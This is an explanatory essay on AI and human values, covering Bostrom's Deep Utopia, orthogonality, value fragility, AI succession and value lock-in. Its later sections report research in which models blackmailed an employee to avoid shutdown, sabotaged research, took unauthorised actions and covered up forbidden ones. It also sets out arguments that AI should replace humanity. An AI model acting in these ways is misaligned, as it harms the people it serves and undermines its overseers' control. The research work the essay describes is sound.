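Changing human drives faces biological and political obstacles. Warmth towards one's own group can come with coldness towards others. In experiments published in 2011 by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, Dutch men who inhaled oxytocin favoured their own group more strongly, which makes the hormone a bad cure for tribalism. The first country to remove aggression from its citizens would be at the mercy of those that had not. Making people more trusting could also remove a check on rulers, because a population that finds it hard to be suspicious is easier to enslave as well as easier to govern well.

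### Five kinds of utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) sets these difficulties aside by assuming that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. He asks what would then be left for them to do, and distinguishes several kinds of utopia, each more radical than the last.

A woman who wants to be fit would have different options in each of five kinds of utopia. In a traditional utopia, with better laws and customs, her town has a good public gym. In a post-scarcity utopia, the best equipment and trainers are free. In a post-work utopia, machines do all the jobs, so she can train all day. In a post-instrumental utopia, human effort serves no practical purpose, and tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps. In a plastic utopia, she can also reshape her mind, so she can feel the glow of a long run without running, or stop caring about fitness.

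Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for losing one's job to a machine. He thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation, and he points to historical groups who lived without regular work. Deep redundancy begins when machines are also better at everything people might do in their free time. Studying, for example, is pointless if a brain edit can install the knowledge. According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom's book suggests that even parents could become redundant, because an AI could be such a good substitute that they would slightly harm their child whenever they did the parenting themselves.

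In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Needs such as paying rent, brushing teeth and feeding children give structure to a day. He wonders whether people without them would turn into contented blobs.

His reply has several layers, the lowest of which is pleasure. He thinks many people dismiss it too quickly and might value it more if they could sample what mature technology would offer. Next comes the texture of experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding something true. People can also pursue activities for their own sake and give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers already do. Carrying the ball to the hole would not achieve a golfer's goal, because the goal includes the rule that only a club may move the ball.

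For those who find such goals fake, Bostrom adds purposes that come from other people. If Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write his wedding speech herself, then only Ann can give him what he wants, even if an AI could write a funnier speech. Similarly, robots that perform a family's rituals do not continue the family's tradition. Bostrom also describes quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, because urgent needs hide them as the sun hides the stars during the day.

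The wedding speech is the best of these examples because nobody contrived it to give Ann something to do. But the purpose it gives her is less secure in a plastic world than in a post-instrumental one. If Ben can rewrite his own mind, he can remove his disappointment in a second, and Ann's effort is again optional. Such purposes survive only if people choose to keep needing one another.

### What the critics object to

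In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) grants that some people would be fully satisfied with such a life, but he is less sure about the rest. According to a well-known theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose every effort is redundant produce none. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and offers a theory of meaning that allows this. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. He also objects that Bostrom suggests great pleasure could make up for a shortage of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh the two.

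The second objection is more serious. Deep utopia is well worth having if ten units of beauty can replace one unit of purpose, but it is a loss, however pleasant it feels, if no amount can. Bostrom could reply that ending disease and agony would justify deep utopia without this comparison. That reply works against someone who would rather keep the present world, but a society could abolish disease and stop well short of making all human effort redundant.

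Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* is skeptical of the layers themselves. In one example, a person arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb it. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, though he observes that most people today do not change the world and still live perfectly good lives. Sport may not last either, since weightlifting loses its suspense if a computer can predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift next year. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without helpful machines, where a climber who falls really dies. Such a zone would need rules about whether someone lying in a crevasse may change their mind, and making those rules would give people work to do.

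Two other critics think Bostrom is wrong about what people in the future would be like. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* argues that anyone able to rewrite themselves would not stay recognisably human for long. The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that the book serves the values of academics in rich Western countries and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. A Buddhist might add that losing one's attachment to purpose is progress. These objections make it hard to predict what anyone in a plastic utopia would want, but people now still have to decide which changes to make first.

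### Four cases

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described an experience machine that gives you any life you like and, while you are inside, makes you believe it is real. He expected most people to refuse because they want to write a great novel, not just have the experience of writing one. Pearce thinks it would be wrong to plug in while other people need help, but he sees no objection once those duties are done and would love to enter one in his old age. His own proposal avoids Nozick's objection because a person with a higher set-point still lives in the real world and writes the actual novel.

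People may also refuse partly out of habit. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine learning that their present life was already a simulation. Only about half wanted to leave it. If reality mattered to people as much as Nozick supposed, nearly all of them should have wanted to leave. But leaving would have meant giving up friends and memories, so the answers are at least as much evidence that people value what they have as that they are indifferent to what is real.

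In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government keeps its subjects content with a drug called soma. Pearce complains that Huxley made soma shallow, and imagines a richer version that would leave people alert and ambitious. That would answer readers who dislike the citizens' empty lives, but it does much less to answer the political objection that the government uses the drug to control people. When workers in the novel riot after losing their ration, the police spray them with soma until they hug each other. A better drug would make this kind of control more effective. The political danger depends on who controls the supply, and people who were born happy would at least not depend on a ration.

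Editing can also be a private matter. A widow might remove her grief the day after her husband's funeral. She would remember him and know he was gone, but it would no longer hurt. A hedonist would approve. Many others would feel that her grief was part of her love, and that someone who could switch it off so soon had not quite understood what she had lost. Pearce's gradients allow a compromise, in which her mood drops from 95 to 75 for a year and she misses him without agony. Whether that still counts as grief depends partly on the definition. Her husband might have wanted her to grieve, since people often hope to be missed. But her life is her own, the harm to anyone else is slight, and most societies would probably let her choose.

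A ruler who edits out his doubt is a different case, because doubt makes a person check a report before ordering an attack, and the people who suffer from his mistakes never agreed to the edit. He may have good reasons for it, such as that doubt keeps him awake and slows him in a crisis. But without doubt he will not feel any need to reverse the edit, and his beliefs could become permanent. The widow also loses a motive to undo her edit, but she can still judge whether it was wise.

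### The reversal test

Many people dislike all such changes and find it hard to say why. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to find out whether these people are simply attached to the way things are. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise the average person's mood should say whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is the best one, or near it, and should explain why. That level did not evolve for our benefit, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best for us.

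A second version of the test accounts for the drawbacks of change itself. Suppose a pollutant is expected to lower everyone's mood permanently, and a safe gene therapy would raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the pollutant disappears. Should everyone now undo the therapy, to avoid becoming happier than they used to be? Anyone who says no has accepted a higher mood than today's, and would find it difficult to object to the therapy in a world with no pollutant. In a simpler, related test, Pearce asks whether we would urge a civilisation of happy aliens to reintroduce suffering, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would.

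The test is good at exposing poorly reasoned objections, but it only shifts the burden of proof, and objectors can sometimes meet it. Moods interact with sleep, appetite and caution, so a level that is not ideal by itself may still suit the rest of the system. The change may be irreversible, in which case waiting has some value even if the new level is probably better. The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it works well for average mood. It works badly for a proposal to replace romantic love with a feeling nobody has had before, because that proposal has no opposite.

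A deeper objection is that attachment to what exists can be a value as well as a bias. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things because they are here, even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. Parents who refuse to exchange their daughter for a slightly nicer child are not reasoning badly. Perhaps human nature deserves some similar loyalty. But this reasoning applies only to the valuable parts of human nature. Most parents would still want their daughter's migraines cured.

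### Which drives are primitive?

Changing what people want requires deciding which drives to remove and which to keep. Natural selection produced both kinds, though writers who want to free people from evolved drives tend to call the bad ones primitive and the good ones human. Parental love kept infants alive, curiosity led people to new food, and a sense of fairness helped them cooperate without being cheated. An evolutionary origin therefore can't discredit jealousy without also discrediting love.

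Knowing that a drive evolved does not settle whether its absence would be a loss. To illustrate the preferences that evolution left us with, Pearce quotes Genghis Khan's boast about the joy of crushing enemies and seeing their families weep. Hanson mentions the same joy as one of the values that Bostrom's utopia leaves out. Most readers will agree with Pearce that losing it would be no loss, but because conquest is cruel, which would be equally true if the drive were learned rather than evolved.

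Harm therefore looks like a better criterion than origin. By that standard, sadism is easy to condemn, but other drives are harder to judge because the same drive often does both good and harm. Partiality toward family leads a mother to sit up all night with her child and an official to hire his nephew. A sense of fairness leads people to share food and to take revenge. The desire for status that Pearce deplores in universities has probably produced some of their best work. Removing such a drive means losing both effects unless someone can separate them, and losing even one part of what people value may spoil much of the rest.

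Another approach is to let people decide which desires they want to have. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has a clear case for an edit, and so does someone who is ashamed of his violent temper. This approach respects differences between people, and it would permit much of what Pearce hopes for, beginning with removing chronic pain and severe depression, which hardly anyone wants to keep. It gives less guidance about children, because their parents would choose their genes before they had any wishes. It also becomes less reliable as the edits go deeper. Someone who can change what he wants can also change what he wants to want, and will then approve of the result whatever it is. His approval afterwards is poor evidence that he chose well, so he has to judge the edit beforehand, using only the values that evolution and upbringing gave him.

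## Whether greater intelligence leads to better values

Anyone who distrusts their own judgment about which drives to keep might prefer to leave the decision to a wiser mind, and some optimists expect advanced AI to be that mind. It would not have inherited our jealousies and tribal loyalties, and it could spend the equivalent of centuries thinking about ethics. Even if it outgrew human control, they argue, it would treat people well, because it would understand better than we do why it should. The argument has three premises:

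1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find them.
3. A mind that finds them will act on them.

If all three are true, it matters much less whether engineers can align AI, because a superintelligence would come to act well whatever goals they gave it. Acting well might still be bad for us, though. If the moral truth is that the best world contains as much pleasure as possible, for example, a superintelligence might take people apart and use their atoms to run simple, blissful minds.

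### Finding moral truths

Moral realists hold that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Anti-realists think that moral claims express or depend on people's attitudes, or that all such claims are false. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism, so it is reasonable, but not safe, to assume that moral truths exist.

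If moral anti-realism is right, there are no objective moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal. If an engineer overestimates the strength of steel, her bridge's collapse will show her the mistake, but the same collapse won't correct the goal of an engineer who wants bridges to fall.

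Even if moral truths exist, greater intelligence might not be enough to discover them. Ethicists can't test their theories by experiment as physicists can, so they rely mostly on intuitions, which come from evolution and upbringing. Optimists say that evolved drives distort these intuitions and that an AI without such drives would judge more accurately. But an AI with no moral intuitions might have no evidence to start from. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection did not shape our intuitions to track independent moral truths, so it would be a coincidence if they matched. If she is right, an AI that began with human intuitions could reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusions.

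History is more encouraging. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning has led people to care about a growing range of others, because it is hard to explain why my suffering should count and a stranger's should not. This may well be part of why people stopped defending slavery. But the people persuaded by such arguments already cared about somebody, and an AI might not care about anyone.

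### Knowing and caring

People often fail to act on their moral views. In a survey published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about their moral opinions and behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the share among the other professors.

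Psychopaths seem to know what is wrong without caring. In a small study published in 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas in much the same way as other offenders and healthy volunteers. The psychologist James Blair had reported in 1995 that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which would suggest that they do not understand morality. But his subjects may have called everything wrong in order to look reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a test that gave offenders less reason to do this and found no such failure overall.

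Some philosophers reply that a person who calls something wrong but feels no motivation to act on it has not made a moral judgment, and is only repeating what others call wrong. On that definition, finding moral truths does guarantee some motivation, but it is much harder to be sure that a superintelligence would find them, because it could predict every human verdict about right and wrong without making a moral judgment of its own.

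Pearce replies more convincingly that agony is bad in a way that nobody who feels it can miss. He argues that a mind that fully understood others would feel their agony as directly as its own, and so would have the same reason to stop it. This could be true of a mind with feelings, but an AI might model pain very accurately without feeling any. A skilled torturer also understands pain, and uses that understanding to inflict it.

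### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and gives each resulting position a score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same program searches just as deeply for ways to lose. A faster computer will make it better at losing but won't change its goal back to winning.

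Bostrom says "almost" because there are some exceptions. A mind as simple as a mouse's cannot want to prove a theorem, and an agent whose final goal is to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also limited to which minds are possible. It could be true even if every practical method of building AI produced kind AIs, so it does not show that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous. It does mean that anyone who expects a superintelligence to be kind has to explain what would make it kind.

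Bostrom's thesis is compatible with moral realism, since a system could plan very well without caring about moral truths. A realist may answer that such a system would not be fully rational. Even if that is correct, a system irrational only in this sense could still defeat us.

### A future with one value missing

If kindness does not come with intelligence, people will have to pass it on to AI. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that they would need to pass on their values in detail, because losing just one crucial value could make the future almost worthless. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Nobody would suffer, and each moment would be wonderful on its own.

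It seems natural to object that any intelligent mind would have to explore, since it cannot find the best experience without trying others. Yudkowsky's answer is that a mind that explores only for the sake of results will soon have explored enough. Suppose it will live for N days. Each day it can either try a new experience, whose value is a random number between 0 and 1, or repeat one it already knows. After k tries, the best one so far has an average value of k/(k + 1). If the mind then repeats that experience for the rest of its life, its expected total is

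k/2 + (N − k) × k/(k + 1).

This is highest when k is about √(2N). In a life of a million days, the mind would explore for about 1,400 days, or less than four years, and then repeat one experience for more than 2,700 years. The longer its life, the smaller the share it would spend exploring. People differ from this mind because they want novelty for its own sake.

It would be hard to fix this with a rule favouring novelty, because the rule would have to separate the repetitions that matter from those that don't. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be no less repetitive if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. But nobody is bored by the laws of physics staying the same every day.

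*Value is Fragile* gives two more examples. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not real discoveries or real friends, would turn itself into an experience machine like Nozick's. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

He would welcome a galaxy full of strange creatures with pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it would come about only if somebody wanted it and worked for it. People who say that the future should go its own way tend to picture interesting aliens rather than a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Calling any change in values an improvement also requires a standard of improvement, which he thinks exists only in human brains.

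### How fragile?

Carlsmith suggests that the best argument for why a small error could matter so much is that two goals can agree in ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes. For example, a school that wants educated pupils and a school that wants high exam scores will both hire good teachers. But if the second school had unlimited power, it could get the highest scores by writing the exams itself and printing the answers on them. A superintelligence could consider far more options than anybody has before, so it would be more likely to find such extremes. Carlsmith stresses that the argument is not airtight, because it leaves open when the two goals stop agreeing.

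How much is lost when a civilisation neglects a value also depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter, a civilisation divides its resources among them, and each contributes the square root of the share it receives. Equal shares give a total of √10, or about 3.16. If the civilisation ignores one of the ten and splits everything equally among the other nine, the total is √9 = 3, which is only 5% less. But if the ten contributions multiply, ignoring one makes the total zero. Consciousness may well work this way, since many people would see no value in a world without it. Humour and music seem more like additions to a good world, so losing one of them would make the world worse without ruining it. Yudkowsky himself says that only some losses would be fatal. How narrow a target a near-best future is depends largely on how many of these there are.

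The AI researcher Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples leave out unusually important things. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she compares human values to a human face, which would be horrible without a nose. Yet image generators learned to draw convincing faces from photographs without anyone listing the parts. An AI could learn human values from human writing in the same way, and its errors might be more like a slightly odd ear than a missing nose.

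This is a good reply, but it covers only ordinary use, such as asking an image generator for a typical face. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched instead for images that an image classifier would score as highly as possible. They found patterns that looked like static or abstract art to people, but that the classifier labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. An AI might likewise have a concept of a good life that is accurate enough for giving excellent advice, but that fails badly if a superintelligence searches for the future that best fits it.

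Carlsmith also notes that the argument for fragility applies to people. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly all value. If every small difference in values were that harmful, almost nobody could trust anybody else with the future, unless people came to agree on reflection. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. If so, small differences between people's values probably wouldn't destroy most of the future's value, but that is reassuring about AI only if AI turns out to be similar enough to us.

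### AI as a rightful successor

Some writers would not mind if the future belonged to minds unlike ours. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and believed people should help them and then bow out when they had nothing left to contribute. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and its founders wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligence and life.

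The strongest form of the successor view is a moral argument that a being's worth depends on what its mind is like, not on its ancestors or what it is made of. Most people already accept this when they think about race, and would accept it if they met friendly aliens. AIs could have richer experiences, closer friendships and deeper understanding than ours, and the same resources could support far more such minds. They would also be our descendants in a sense, since they would have learned from our books and conversations, and sensible people don't expect their grandchildren to share all their opinions. Most of us would think it a pity if earlier apes had stopped humans from evolving in order to stay in charge, and perhaps we are now in the same position as those apes.

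Supporters sometimes rely on weaker arguments. Sutton has said that succession is inevitable because no single authority can prevent it and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources. Early proponents of effective accelerationism claimed that the universe favours structures that capture and use up energy well, and that intelligence is very good at this. Both claims are about fitness, which does not establish worth. Wildfires use up energy quickly and weeds can take over an orchard, but neither fact makes them valuable.

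The moral argument depends on the successors being conscious, though not on their fitness. If it doesn't feel like anything to be one of them, nobody would be left to benefit from the change. There is no accepted theory of whether a computer can be conscious, and asking AI systems doesn't help much, because a model trained on human writing would describe feelings whether it had them or not. A defender could reply that if a civilisation of successors would be worth ten times as much as ours if conscious and nothing if not, a 20% chance of consciousness would give it twice the expected value of ours. But nobody has to take that gamble now. Humanity could first try to find out whether such minds are conscious, and would lose only the extra value it could have had during the delay.

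About eight billion living people have also not consented to being replaced. Arena Magazine's reviewer of *Deep Utopia* hopes to see a post-human future even if it means "the end of us", but she can accept that risk only for herself. A defender might reply that no generation consents to the next one, which is true, but children don't usually kill their parents or take their property. Succession would be much easier to defend if it happened because people freely chose to have fewer children or to turn themselves into something else.

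It is also unclear why AI successors would need to replace anyone. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so they could leave the Sun to humanity while giving up only a tiny fraction of their resources. If such minds would be conscious and happy, the moral argument gives a reason to create them, but not much reason to get rid of people to make room for them.

### Experiments on current models

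Whether AI inherits human values is partly an empirical question. Language models first learn to predict human writing, and developers then train them further to be useful assistants. In its work on what it calls the persona selection model, Anthropic says this process appears to produce human-like behaviour by default, without developers having to work to instil it. That supports Grace's view that AI can absorb human concepts, though human writing portrays bad values as well as good ones.

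In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to prevent a model from acting like a villain. They tested it in fictional scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. In one, the model is reading a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

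The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such examples, it fell to about 1%.

A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer. After learning to give good advice, the model behaved better when it faced temptation itself. It also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained directly on temptations. The quality of the answers was crucial. The researchers had Claude rewrite each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and without this step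 the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different texts about the values they are meant to have. This illustrates orthogonality on a small scale, since nothing suggests that one model was more intelligent than the other.

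Bad values can spread too. OpenAI describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. Its researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that becomes stronger when this happens, and they could make the model behave better or worse by adjusting it. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed the AI safety researcher Owain Evans for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reports that stronger models are more vulnerable to this effect, which counts against the idea that intelligence protects good values. But the way misbehavior spreads also suggests that models learn character traits in groups, in which case an AI that acquired most human values might be less likely to miss a crucial one.

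### When good training does not spread

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they knew to be forbidden. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during security tests. The company blames its own poor security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

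Removing bad examples from training data is less effective than one might expect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced a tendency to blackmail partly to the model that wrote the training answers. Dropping a small set of prompts did not remove the tendency, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. They still don't know which features of the data passed it on.

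*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

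Lindsey's conclusion is compatible with the success of *Teaching Claude Why*, because Lindsey describes what usually happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found some whose effects carried over well. Together, the two findings suggest that good values can carry over to new situations but that nobody can yet reliably predict when they will. Developers can deal with this uncertainty by testing each method and discarding those that fail, as long as a failure does no lasting harm.

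### From current models to superintelligence

These experiments make it harder to believe that intelligence alone would give an AI good values, because values depend so much on training. They also make the most pessimistic reading of *Value is Fragile* less plausible, since models have learned a great deal of human morality from text without anyone specifying it in detail. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that if he had to pick whose values, after ideal reflection, should count, he would probably choose Claude 3 Opus over a median human, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

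One reason to worry is that tests can't rule out rare failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests. But if a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar decisions, and a superintelligence might make many more decisions than that. Most of them would also be unlike the tests, so the failure rate might be higher than 0.3%. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't exclude situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action, and that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem.

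A superintelligence would also have options that current models lack, including extreme ones where a nearly correct goal leads to terrible results. It might reflect on its values and change them, and experiments on current models give little idea of what its new values would be.

Behaviour in tests may not even reveal what a model values now. A model that cares about people and a model that only wants its developers' approval will behave the same way while the developers can see what they do. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by examining the models' internal activity. Lindsey thinks this is becoming more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could also give a model a real chance to seize power and see whether it takes it, but they might not be able to take power back from a superintelligence.

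## How values and institutions could be locked in

A superintelligence that nobody could remove from power would be one example of lock-in. Perfectly obedient AI could also lead to lock-in, because whoever gave the orders could use the AI to keep their own values or laws in force for as long as civilisation lasts. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI will make it technically possible to do this for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but says much less about whether anyone will.

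### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say an event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Suppose five constitutions each have a 20% chance of governing the world in the distant future. A war that leaves one with a 96% chance and the others with 1% each has locked in a constitution. These are the chances a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so merely becoming more confident about an outcome doesn't lock it in.

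They worry most about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They don't require lock-in to be permanent, and include cases that last millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is.

An outcome is locked in when it could have been different but has become very hard to change. Path-dependence, which means that an outcome depends on accidents of history, doesn't imply lock-in. Swedes drove on the left for historical reasons, but their government moved them to the right in a single morning in 1967. Stability doesn't imply lock-in either. The Moon will go on orbiting the Earth for a very long time, but that was never in doubt. Lock-in also differs from stagnation, since a society can stop progressing for a thousand years and then recover, and a locked-in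 society could grow very fast while keeping the same values.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers to discuss persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. A rule about which side of the road to drive on might last a million years and still not meet the last condition. He regards lock-in as a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

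*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This seems to exclude cases where a ruler could easily change something but will never want to. For example, an immortal queen might be able to abolish her state religion by signing a piece of paper, but if she never wants to, her subjects will live under it for a million years. The definition based on uncertainty includes this case, because once she is in power no other religion has much of a chance. It also avoids the question of whether a machine "can" do something that its designers built it never to want.

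A permanent cycle of boom and bust is harder to classify. If civilisation repeatedly grows for three centuries and then collapses, no state of society lasts, so a definition that requires a lasting state doesn't clearly cover it. Under the definition based on uncertainty, some features of this future can be locked in while others are not. The cycle itself is locked in if civilisation once had a fair chance of escaping it and now has almost none. Whether the millionth year falls in a boom or a bust isn't locked in, because nobody can tell which it will be.

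Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition doesn't distinguish a tyrant's whim from the settled opinion of a society that has thought for centuries and remains willing to change its mind. Lock-in is therefore not necessarily bad under this definition, since a permanent ban on slavery would count.

### Why regimes have ended so far

Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were so obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to conquer it or to make its officials doubt their system.

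The deaths of rulers also change regimes, though it is unclear how much. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because coups and defeats remove many dictators before old age does, but a dictator's death can still allow ideological change. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin in 1956 only because Stalin was dead.

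New technology changes which values prosper. Farming brought people together in large settlements and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity. The remaining threat to lock-in would be rebellion. Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for 24 years and fell within days in December 1989 once the army changed sides, which AI soldiers aligned with the ruler would never do.

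None of these threats has to exist forever, so Finnveden and colleagues conclude that past instability is weak evidence about the future. But a regime would have to remove nearly all of them to last very long. For example, if foreigners, succession, technology and rebellion each ended 1% of regimes a year, the average regime would last 25 years. Removing the succession threat by curing ageing would extend that to only 33 years, and removing any three of the four threats would extend it to 100.

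### Storing values, acting on them and fending off threats

People first handed down their values by word of mouth and later in writing, which lasts longer but still has to be interpreted. The American Bill of Rights forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and judges still disagree about what those are. With AGI, an institution could store a mind as well as a text. Whenever a new question came up, officials could run the mind, describe the case and ask for its verdict.

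Digital error correction can keep such a file free of mistakes for an extremely long time, and copies in different places protect it from local accidents. As an illustration, suppose an institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces the lost ones every New Year. It will lose all ten in the same year with probability

0.01^10 = 10^(−20).

The universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Much of this safety comes from the repairs. Without them, the last of the ten copies would be gone after about 290 years on average.

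Real copies are never fully independent. They might share a software flaw, or someone might order all of them deleted. If such a shared failure has a one-in-a-million chance each year, expected survival falls to about a million years, and adding copies beyond the tenth would not help.

An institution's stored values have no effect if its staff ignore them. Human officials want status, security and families as well as the success of their institution, whereas an AI might pursue only the institution's success. That would require aligned AI, which developers can't yet guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier form of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI, which would let it use systems that were slow and expensive to check. And the AI's values need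 not be exactly right. An AI enforcing a ban on doomsday weapons, for example, could misjudge a few unusual cases as long as it stopped the obvious ones.

An AI that acts in the world also has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Suppose its task is to preserve democracy, and a man who has made a million digital copies of himself demands a million votes. The institution could restart several copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the case. If their verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something had gone wrong. AIs doing routine work could return to a tested state every day, and those that had to learn more could work under supervisors that had learned less.

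Outside threats, such as natural disasters, would remain. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, as in the example above. Large asteroids and eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, so machines, which can run on nuclear power, would be safer than humans.

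An institution trying to lock itself in would need to watch hostile people. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one AI to each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. Past trends range from a sixfold to a 300-fold fall in price per decade. If they continued, the annual cost would fall a hundredfold, to $7 trillion, in 8 to 26 years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space. They are less sure about hacking, because one flaw could do more damage in a world with centralised power.

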